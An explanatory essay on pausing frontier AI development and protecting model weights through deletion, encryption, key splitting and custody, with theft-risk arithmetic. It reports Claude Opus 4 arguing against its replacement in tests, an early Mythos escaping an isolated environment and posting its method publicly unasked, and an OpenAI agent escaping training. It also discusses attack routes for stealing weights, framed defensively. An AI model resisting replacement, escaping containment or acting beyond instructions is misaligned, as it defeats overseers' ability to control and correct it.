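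Isolating a model from outside networks has limits too. RAND's list of attacks includes ways into networks with no outside connection, as well as bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. RAND also names Iran's nuclear programme among the heavily protected organisations that have suffered severe breaches.

Stricter security may also worsen relations with staff, because the company may have to introduce integrity tests, device bans and closer monitoring just after cancelling a launch that its employees had worked towards. Engineers who already resent the pause could take the new rules as a sign of distrust. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends surveying employees about how stricter rules would affect their work. A developer would do better to consult staff and introduce the measures well before it needs to pause.

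### Matching security to the length of a pause

The level of security a pause requires depends mainly on which attackers have time to prepare and act. A longer pause also lowers the risk that is acceptable in each month, because the same total risk has to be spread over more months.

The security a pause requires depends as much on the developer's lead over its rivals as on the length of the pause. If rivals catch up after seven months, protecting the developer's advantage does not require SL5 for all of a two-year pause, although keeping a dangerous capability away from criminals may. If a model is no better than those on sale and its developer withholds it only because it behaves badly, SL3 may be enough however long the pause lasts.

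The table below applies to a model that stays well ahead of its rivals throughout the pause. The boundaries are approximate. Based on the December assessments, OpenAI and Anthropic might be barely ready for a short pause, but neither could protect a model in regular use through a medium one. For a long pause, even the best storage might fail, so the developer should also consider deleting the weights.

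| Length of pause | Attackers with time to act | Security if the company keeps using the model | Security if the model is in isolated storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: up to 3 months | Criminals, insiders, and states already inside the network | Full SL3 before the announcement, and a search for existing intruders | SL3 at the storage site, and a search for stray copies |
| Medium: 3 to 12 months | The same, plus new standard operations by leading states | SL4 wherever the model runs, built largely in advance | SL4 at the storage site |
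| Long: more than 12 months | The same, plus top-priority operations by the strongest states | SL5, which RAND judged impossible in 2024 | As close to SL5 as possible, with government help |

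## Deleting, locking or handing over the weights

A developer that stops using a model still has to decide what to do with its weights. It can delete them, encrypt them and leave them idle, or place them in custody, so that the developer no longer controls them alone. Weights that are kept need protection from state hackers, from employees who object to the pause, and from courts or criminals who demand them. They may also need protection from the developer itself, which could change its mind when a rival catches up or money runs short.

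### Deleting every copy

Once a company deletes every copy of a model's weights, nobody can steal them. Deletion can also end the company's formal duty to guard the model. Companies that sign the *Safety and Security Chapter* of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them.

The hard part of deleting a model is finding every copy. During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, so that it can resume after a crash. A late checkpoint can be nearly as good as the finished model, and a thief who finds one from nine-tenths of the way through training has to run only the last tenth. The developer also has to find backups, compressed copies that are cheaper to run, variants made for safety tests, and copies held by cloud providers and partners. It has to delete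 any distilled versions that have picked up the dangerous skill, and any collections of the model's answers large enough to distil from.

Suppose there are 40 copies of the weights and a search has a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds them all is 0.99⁴⁰, about 67%. With ten copies it is about 90%. Ordinary deletion also usually removes only the disk's record of where a file is. The data stay on the disk until something overwrites them, so the developer has to wipe or shred the drives.

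Proving that the deletion was complete is harder still. A company that shows an inspector a shredded drive still cannot prove that nobody kept another copy. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures, and to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The risk of perjury gives executives a good reason to search thoroughly, but it doesn't help if an employee has a copy the executives don't know about. A rival government would have little reason to believe such a statement.

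Stronger proof would require preparation before training. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, suggests that the owner of a dangerous model may want to keep the weights hidden even from itself, starting with the first stage of training. If every copy that left the protected hardware was encrypted, destroying the key makes them all useless, including any the company has forgotten. An inspector could then concentrate on the hardware that held the key.

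Deleting the weights works well against a state that has not yet broken in. If the state has already copied them, deletion leaves it as the only holder, and the developer can no longer study the model it may have to defend against. A developer that is unsure whether it would notice a theft should take this risk seriously.

Announcing a deletion date would give a dissenting employee a deadline for copying the weights, so the developer should cut off access first and tell staff afterwards. The same precaution makes sense for AI agents. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that, in tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and misbehaved when it had no ethical way to prevent it.

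Once a company deletes the weights, neither threats nor a court order can make it hand them over. But a court might forbid the deletion, since companies involved in a lawsuit generally have to keep relevant evidence.

Deletion is weaker protection against the developer's own change of mind, because the company still has its data, code and settings, as well as employees who remember how they built the model. It can train the model again for roughly the cost of the final run, without repeating the failed experiments. In its March 2025 safety policy, Anthropic used an estimate that better algorithms make training 2.8 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $36 million in a year and $13 million in two, even if chips got no cheaper. The company would still need to take chips away from other work for weeks or months, and it would have to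 repeat the safety tests because the new model would not be identical.

A board that fears it will be tempted later might still value that delay. But deletion would give thieves more reason to steal the training recipe, which limits on outgoing data do little to protect. A rival that stole the recipe would still have to train the model, so deletion makes theft slower and more expensive to exploit, but not pointless.

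### Anthropic's promises to delete and to preserve

Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed deletion as a last resort. Under the October 2024 version (Anthropic, 2024), if a model needed ASL-3 security that the company could not yet provide, Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If these could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights". The company expected this to be necessary only rarely and kept the clause through the May 2025 version.

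The deletion clause mentioned only ASL-3, which mostly excluded state attackers, so a model that only a foreign intelligence service could steal would not have triggered it. The policy called for stronger security for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress, but it did not extend the deletion clause to them. Anthropic also said it might lower its requirements if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without similar safeguards.

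On 4 November 2025 Anthropic, by contrast, promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of every model it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company existed. It wanted to keep old models available for research and for users who valued them. It also cited the chance that models have morally relevant preferences, and the risk that a model facing replacement might misbehave. The company described preservation as a low-cost way to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors".

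For nearly four months, Anthropic promised both to preserve its models' weights and to delete weights it could not protect. These promises would have conflicted if a model already in use had turned out to need protection that Anthropic could not provide. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published in January, eased the conflict by allowing exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy the following month, and the July 2026 version has no deletion clause, though the company still promises to preserve weights.

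The preservation promise allows Anthropic to delete a model that it shelves soon after training. Once staff use a model heavily, as they do Model 2, the promise applies. A developer with such a policy should therefore decide whether to delete a model before its staff start using it heavily.

Most models that Anthropic preserves are poor targets for theft because newer ones are better. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to all paying subscribers of its chat service, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A model withheld because of a dangerous skill is a more attractive target.

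### Locking the file and splitting the key

Encryption scrambles the weights so that nobody can use them without a key. AES-256, a standard method, uses a 32-byte key, so the developer has to guard 32 bytes instead of several terabytes. This helps against an outside hacker, who needs both the file and the key, but an employee could copy the key onto a slip of paper. The key is therefore safer if no one person has it.

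In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key among several people so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. If the chosen number is three, the developer hides the key in a parabola and gives each holder one point on it. Three points determine the parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two.

Suppose the key is 11 and any three of five holders should be able to rebuild it. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17, so the only possible values are 0 to 16. The developer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and writes

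f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

The key is f(0), which nobody receives. Holder 3's share is f(3) = 11 + 9 + 45 = 65, which leaves a remainder of 14. The five shares are:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 2 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 15 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key with a formula that works for any parabola:

f(0) = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 6 − 9 + 14 = 11

Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. For example, holders 2, 3 and 4 calculate 6 × 3 − 8 × 14 + 3 × 1 = −91, then add 17 six times to get 11.

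If only holders 1 and 2 cooperate, they can work out from the formula that the key is f(3) − 3. They don't know f(3), which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, so the key is too, and they know no more about it than a stranger does. Real systems use far larger numbers, but the reasoning is the same. A faster computer would not help the two holders, because they don't have enough information to determine the key.

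If each of the five holders has a 5% chance of betraying the developer or giving in to threats in a given year, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single keeper. If each also has a 5% chance of losing their share, the chance of losing the key for good is again about 0.12%.

These figures assume that the holders act independently, which is unlikely during an unpopular pause if all five are employees. If they all live in one country, a court there could order them all to cooperate. The developer should choose people with different employers, preferably in different countries. Outside holders also make it harder for the company to reverse its decision, but only if its own executives hold fewer than three of the shares.

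Secure storage for locked weights is also a good place for decoys. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) listed fake model weights among the traps it planned to set for intruders. Once encrypted, a fake file looks just like a real one, so a thief could spend weeks copying the wrong files.

A thief who copies the encrypted file can keep it until the key becomes available, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later". The key might come from a bribed employee years later, or from an advance in codebreaking. AES-256 should hold up fairly well, because the best known general quantum attack would still leave it about as strong as a 128-bit key. The public-key encryption that many systems use to protect the file's key in transit or storage is often weaker, since a large quantum computer could break the common types. The undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found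 in 2026 are another reason for caution.

The developer can re-encrypt its own copy of the weights with a better method, but it can't do this to a stolen copy, which may become readable later. Deleting the weights by destroying the key has the same weakness. Decryption ten years later hardly matters if the model's value lies in a seven-month lead, but it might matter if the model can help design biological weapons.

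### Running a locked model

Locking the weights with encryption fully protects them only while the model is idle. To use the model for research, the developer has to decrypt the weights in memory so that the chips can do calculations with them. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it could not yet handle AI models at the necessary scale and speed.

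Confidential computing narrows this gap. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, it relies on an isolated area of the computer, called a trusted execution environment, that decrypts data only when a calculation needs it. Even someone who controls the operating system should not be able to read what is inside. In a check called attestation, the hardware signs a record of the software it has loaded, and a key server releases the key to the weights only if that record matches the approved version.

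The chips have improved quickly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, did not encrypt its main memory or the direct links between chips. The next generation, Blackwell, does both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects the weights in the memory of the ordinary processor and the AI chips, and on the connections between them. If it works as designed, neither a hacker who takes over the host machine nor a cloud provider's administrator can simply copy the model.

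A state hacker would look for other ways in. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several that confidential computing does not stop, including flaws in the software that runs the model, physical attacks, and side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or power use. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) adds that NVIDIA's design does not cover attackers who open the chip's package to probe its memory. RAND, however, asks for confidential computing that protects against physical attacks at SL4 and SL5. A state with an agent inside the data centre therefore remains a threat.

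According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, anyone who can edit the rules for releasing the key can in effect decrypt the weights, so an insider may not need to attack the hardware. An attacker could also bring back an old approved version of the software with a known flaw, if the developer forgot to withdraw that version's access to the key. Requiring three of the five key holders to approve any change to the rules would make both attacks harder.

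Confidential computing is better suited to safety research that only questions the model and studies its answers, because this requires one fixed program, which outsiders can audit in advance. Researchers who retrain the model or examine its internal workings keep changing their programs, and any of these might leak the weights. The Pattern Labs paper's design does not cover such work. A developer could audit every experiment, which would be slow, or trust its researchers, which would weaken the protection. Either way, an authorised user could still misuse the model or collect its answers for distillation.

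### Choosing a custodian

Handing over the weights reduces the risk of theft only if the developer gives up its own copies. Suppose the monthly chance of theft is 1% at the developer and 0.5% at a better-protected custodian. Over a year, the chance of theft is 11.4% if only the developer has a copy, 5.8% if only the custodian does, and 16.5% if both do.

A government vault probably offers the best protection against foreign hackers. Governments have armed guards, staff with security clearances and classified knowledge of how other states attack. But the NSA and CIA have both lost secret hacking tools. A government also has its own uses for a model that can find software flaws, and the developer might be unable to stop it from using the model for attacks. Handing over the weights protects the developer from coercion by foreign states, but it means giving in to its own government. Rivals might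 see the transfer as a military step and try harder to steal the model.

A private escrow agent has less reason to use the model. Software companies already pay such agents to hold source code and release it to customers if the company goes bankrupt. A similar contract could specify who may open an AI model and under what conditions. Escrow might also help Anthropic, which says it will try to find a way to preserve its models' weights even if the company ceases to exist. But an ordinary escrow firm would struggle to stop a state from stealing the weights, and it would have to obey the courts where it operates. If several developers used the same firm, one break-in could expose all their models.

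An international body that held the weights could make it harder for any one government to use the model secretly. But creating one would take years of negotiation, and its staff would come from countries that spy on each other. There is some precedent for shared custody in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for member states that cannot buy it elsewhere. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing the stock, but a similar check would not reveal that someone had copied the model, because copying leaves the original intact.

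A developer could keep the encrypted weights in one vault and split the key into five shares, any three of which would unlock them. It could keep one share and give the others to its government, an escrow agent and two foreign institutions. A court or a kidnapper would then have to force three holders to cooperate. Attackers would have most to gain by waiting until the holders met to unlock the weights.

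### The two smallpox repositories

Governments have already tried custody with the smallpox virus. A thief could grow more of the virus from one stolen sample, much as a thief could duplicate a model's weights from one copy. In the mid-1970s about 75 laboratories held samples. In 1978 a medical photographer caught smallpox at the University of Birmingham, in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory, and died. The case added to the pressure on laboratories to give up their stocks. By the mid-1980s they had destroyed their declared samples or sent them to one of two authorised repositories, in the United States and the Soviet Union. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects both repositories, which are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian research centre in Siberia.

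Having two repositories instead of 75 left far fewer places where an accident or theft could happen, but the arrangement relied on the custodians' good faith. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after moving to the United States in 1992 that the Soviet Union had produced large quantities of smallpox as a weapon in the 1980s. If so, one of the two custodians was misusing the virus while trusted to keep it safe. Vector itself had been part of the weapons programme.

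The collection was also incomplete. In July 2014 staff clearing out a cold-storage room at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found six forgotten vials of the virus that probably dated from the 1950s. Tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow. The United States was one of the official custodians, and its laboratories were supposed to have given up their samples about 30 years earlier.

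In 1996, WHO's member states set 30 June 1999 as the date for destroying the official stocks of smallpox virus. As the date approached, they postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 they dropped the deadline so that research could continue. They reviewed the question in 2011 and 2014 but set no new date.

Supporters of destroying the smallpox stocks argued that any stock could escape or fall into the wrong hands, and that scientists had already recorded the virus's genetic sequence. Opponents wanted to keep live virus for developing drugs and vaccines, in case someone had a hidden stock. Research on live virus helped produce tecovirimat, which American regulators approved in 2018 as the first drug for treating smallpox. That year, Canadian researchers published how they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Destroying the stocks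 could no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone, just as deleting a model's weights does not erase the method for training it.

Temporary custody of an AI model could become permanent in the same way. Someone may always have another use for the model, and rivals may not trust each other to destroy their copies.

### What research and defence remain possible

A developer can do some defensive work before it deletes or locks the weights, such as spending several weeks using the model to find and report software flaws. The list of flaws would also be worth stealing until software makers had fixed them. The table shows what each option allows afterwards.

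| Option | Safety research | Defensive use |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Only on saved test results and other models | Only repairs based on what the model has already found |
| Locked and idle | None until the key holders open the file | None until the key holders open the file |
| Locked, with confidential computing | Question-and-answer tests; retraining and study of the internals only through audited programs | Searches for software flaws by approved users |
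| Government vault | Whatever the government allows, probably by researchers with security clearances | Strong for government networks; others depend on what it shares |
| Private escrow | None in storage; more if the contract provides secure computing | Only for users the contract names |
| International body | Joint research, if members agree and provide chips | Potentially the widest sharing, but slow to approve |

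## Pausing before or after the model is trained

A developer that pauses before training a model creates no new weights for a foreign intelligence service to steal or a resentful engineer to leak. If it pauses after training, the chance of a theft or leak builds up for as long as it keeps the weights. Deleting them gives much the same protection as never training the model, but only if the developer deletes every copy before anyone takes one.

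Pausing before training also requires much less security from the developer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could yet protect a finished model in regular use through a long pause. If either put off training its next model for years, it would not have to reach SL4 for that model during that time.

### What stays exposed

A developer that pauses before training still has everything it would have used to train the model, and the recipe is probably the most valuable part. A rival that stole the recipe and had enough chips could train the model itself, and the developer would have nothing comparable to study or defend itself with. A stolen recipe takes longer to exploit than stolen weights, but limits on outgoing data do little to protect it. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* mentions a leak of Anthropic source code around the time of the Mythos announcement.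 A security researcher thought such leaks shortened the time adversaries need to catch up.

The training data is exposed too, including the tasks and scoring programs for reinforcement learning, which take years to build up. Anthropic has thousands of these, and a rival could use them to improve its own model.

A training run produces partly trained checkpoints from the start. If a developer cancels the run halfway, the latest checkpoint may already be better than any model on sale. A developer that cancels before the run starts has only small trial models, which are of little use except to show that the training recipe works.

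Idle chips create a different kind of risk. They lose value quickly, so the company will be under pressure to use them or rent them out, perhaps to a rival training a similar model. If they stay idle while research continues, the first model after the pause may improve on its predecessor by much more than usual.

### What a finished model makes possible

Researchers who pause before training can study only weaker models, and may not find the problems that matter in the stronger one. If they pause after training it, they can test its behaviour, examine its internal workings and try safeguards on it.

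They can also use it for defence. When Anthropic announced Mythos, more than 99% of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched, according to Digital Watch. If Anthropic had never trained Mythos, those flaws would still have existed, and defenders would have had to find them another way before an attacker did.

Finally, people who would ignore a forecast may take a finished model seriously. On the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large banks to warn them about Mythos. British financial regulators began urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre. A company's prediction of what its next model might do would probably not have prompted either response.

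However, a developer that pauses after training could guard the model for the whole pause without learning whether the pause was necessary. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised controlled trial and much other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

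### Bostrom's case for pausing at the end

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that we should develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) quickly, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die without some great medical advance.

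His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence lets everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everybody, launching still raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Waiting may be better still, because safety work lowers the risk, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best wait, in years, is

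t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from an immediate launch, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the best wait is about 2.6 years.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work proceeds at a steady rate. He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the real system, with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. In his model, the best pause then often lasts months or a few years. In many scenarios, it is also best to speed up beforehand so that the period of rapid safety progress starts sooner.

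Bostrom particularly likes the case in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months.

Bostrom does not mention theft or leaks, and comes closest when he warns that campaigning for a pause might intensify competition between states. Theft matters to his argument because it can end a leader's pause early and give the model to someone who doesn't intend to pause.

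To extend his example to theft, suppose thieves have a 2% chance of stealing the weights each month, and that a thief who succeeds launches the system on the date the pause would have ended. The thief has done less safety work, so that launch carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. The table shows the chance that someone alive today survives both the wait and the launch.

| Length of pause | No theft | 2% chance of theft a month |
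|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 1 year | 88% | 84% |
| 2 years | 90% | 81% |
| 3 years | 90% | 77% |

With these invented risks, theft shortens the best pause from about two and a half years to about one, and makes a three-year pause worse than no pause. This supports Bostrom's advice to keep the pause short. If most of the safety gains come in the first few months, as he expects, a short pause captures them before much theft risk builds up.

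His advice to hurry beforehand is weaker, because speeding up training also leaves less time to build defences. RAND thought that protection against the most capable states might take until about 2029. A developer that reaches the capability two years sooner may have to spend its most productive months of safety research with weights it cannot protect.

Others object to the argument as a whole. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls it a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström, in *full speed ahead*). A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the paper, *optimal timing for superintelligence*, complains that a social planner decides when to take the risk without asking the people who would bear it. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who gives weight to future generations would accept a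 longer delay for a small reduction in extinction risk. Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy.

### Halting before such systems exist

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants the world to stop much earlier. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly doom humanity. According to Bostrom's summary of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a global treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure to support it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

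A ban this broad deals with most of what a single company leaves exposed when it stops before training. A stolen recipe is much less useful if nobody is allowed to assemble the chips to run it, and recipes would improve more slowly under a ban on algorithm research. Governments could also check compliance with part of the ban. Bostrom suggests inspectors could verify that the largest AI data centres are idle during a joint pause.

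Today's models would still exist under such a ban, and their weights would become more valuable because nobody could lawfully build better ones. A state that joined the treaty and cheated would have good reason to steal them as a starting point. Bostrom lists this kind of cheating in covert programmes among the ways a pause can fail, along with the danger that a tightly enforced ban becomes permanent or leads to totalitarian control.

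In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, made a less drastic proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A delay that long practically has to come before training. If a developer trained such a system now and held it for 13 years at a constant 2% monthly risk of theft, the chance of losing the weights would be about 96%. Even at 0.1% a month it would be 14%.

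### Abilities that nobody aimed for

A developer that wants to stop just before a dangerous model exists has to know which training run will produce it. Mythos's hacking skill came from the same general improvements that made it better at repairing software, so a rule against training models to hack would not have prevented that skill.

Developers' safety policies try to solve this by naming in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without enough safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical skills to make and use biological weapons. But these policies depend on tests to detect such capabilities, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned that capability tests were not on track to fill the role people expected of them.

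Predictions made before training are less reliable still. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that governments based their rules largely on the assumption that larger runs of pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) produce more capable models. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A limit on the size of a pretraining run can miss a model that gains its dangerous skill later.

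If general improvement can produce dangerous skills by itself, then any run meant to beat the current best model might produce something dangerous. A cautious developer that stops whenever a run carries that risk would have to stop improving its models altogether, which brings it close to MIRI's position.

### Stopping midway

A compromise is to start training and test the model at set points. At each point, the developer saves a checkpoint, tests it for dangerous abilities, and continues training only if the results are below a limit it chose beforehand.

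How well this works depends on how far apart the tests are. Suppose the developer starts testing when a run has used a tenth of its planned computing power, and tests again each time the total doubles. The developer needs only four or five tests, but a dangerous ability that appears just after one of them could go unnoticed until the run has used twice as much computing power. If the developer tests after every 10% increase, it catches the ability much sooner but needs about 25 tests.

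A checkpoint can also seem safer than it is. Many skills become visible only after reinforcement learning, so testers must give each checkpoint a short version of the later training to see what skills it could gain. This adds cost and creates additional dangerous variants to guard. If a test finds dangerous skills, the developer already has weights worth stealing, although a thief would need the chips and skill to finish the training.

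The tests can go wrong. In one exercise, Anthropic's researchers told an early version of Mythos to try to escape from an isolated computing environment and contact the researcher in charge. It broke out, gained internet access and emailed the researcher. It also posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Tests run midway through training therefore need strong isolation, starting with the first checkpoint.

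OpenAI's September 2026 halt shows that a company can pause partway through training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its training environment. OpenAI said this came "at a real competitive cost". The halt was caused by an incident rather than a test result crossing a limit set in advance. A developer cannot count on seeing signs that a model is dangerous before its training is finished.

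### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that several developers could agree on before training their next models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested basing these limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten probability has a perplexity of 10, and a lower figure means better predictions. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss, which is about 2.3 in this example.

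Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. As Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

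Loss has an advantage as a trigger because a developer can measure it throughout pretraining. A company could stop at the limit with an unfinished model, before reinforcement learning made it a capable hacker or researcher. But someone still has to decide which loss is dangerous. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that after OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

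Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) sets out in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

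The main problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thought companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic had evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

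Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among open models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as at the open frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that rate held under a limit, an ability one year away would instead take about two years to arrive, with a range of 16 months to nearly three years. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would carry over to the leading closed models. Such a limit would delay the creation of dangerous weights but not prevent it.

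Kaplan wants developers to track, alongside loss, a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers than loss is, but a developer can measure the first two properly only once it has a trained model, whereas loss is available earlier. Neither proposal avoids this trade-off, although a developer could use loss to decide when to start testing more often.

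Publishing such measurements also helps thieves choose a target. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. According to thezvi, they show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. A foreign intelligence service could learn from this that OpenAI had a better model than the ones it was selling. Developers could instead report their figures confidentially to an inspector, but this would make the limits harder for the public to trust.

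### When the model is worth the risk

If a developer trains a model and then pauses for a year at a 2% monthly risk of theft, the chance of losing it is 21.5%. Let B be the value of having the model during that year for research, defence and persuading others, beyond what weaker models could provide. Let H be the harm a theft would do. Training first is better if

B > 0.215 × H

The benefit of having the model must therefore be more than about a fifth of the harm its theft would do. The developer should count only the extra harm from theft of the new weights, since its recipe and older models are at risk whether it pauses before or after training.

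The required value of B is lower if a theft matters only because the developer loses its lead. If that lead starts at seven months and shrinks steadily, the expected loss over the year is about 6% of the harm from a theft on the first day, so B only needs to exceed that 6%. For a model that could help kill millions of people no matter when it was stolen, B must exceed a full fifth of the harm.

So far the rule assumes that nobody else will build the model. Let s be the chance that a rival trains an equally dangerous one during the year, and suppose this does as much harm as a theft. A theft then adds harm only if no rival succeeds, so its expected harm falls to 0.215 × (1 − s) × H. Having the model also becomes more useful, because the developer can use it to prepare for the rival's. If D is the value of that preparation, the rule becomes

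B + s × D > 0.215 × (1 − s) × H

For illustration, let H be 100, B 10 and D 20.

| Chance that a rival trains it | Value of having the model | Expected harm from theft | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 21.5 | Stop before training |
| 10% | 12 | 19.4 | Stop before training |
| 30% | 16 | 15.1 | Train, then pause |
| 50% | 20 | 10.8 | Train, then pause |

The answer changes when the rival's chance reaches about 28%. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the effect of rivals, because a model that a rival finishes in December does not undo the harm from a theft the previous January. The effect also depends on who the rival is. If a careful company in the same country trains the model, a hostile state still gains by stealing it and now has two places to steal it from.

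A rival was likely to build a model similar to Mythos. Digital Watch relays a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in offensive hacking, and says analysts expected public models to match Mythos within one or two generations. If Anthropic had not trained Mythos, a similar model would probably have arrived months later, and defenders would have lost their head start.

But training the model may encourage others to follow, so a leader can't treat the rival's chance as fixed. Suppose the chance is 30% if the leader stops and 50% if it trains. The extra 20 points add 20 units of expected harm to the 10.8 from theft, for a total of 30.8, while having the model is worth only 20. Stopping before training is then better again, even though training would be better if the chance stayed at 30%.

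An agreement that binds rivals, by contrast, lowers the chance that anyone trains the model. If that chance is 10% or less in this example, pausing before training is better for everyone who joins the agreement. A company with close rivals and no agreement has a stronger case for training the model and then pausing briefly, provided its decision doesn't speed up its rivals and it has built the defences beforehand.
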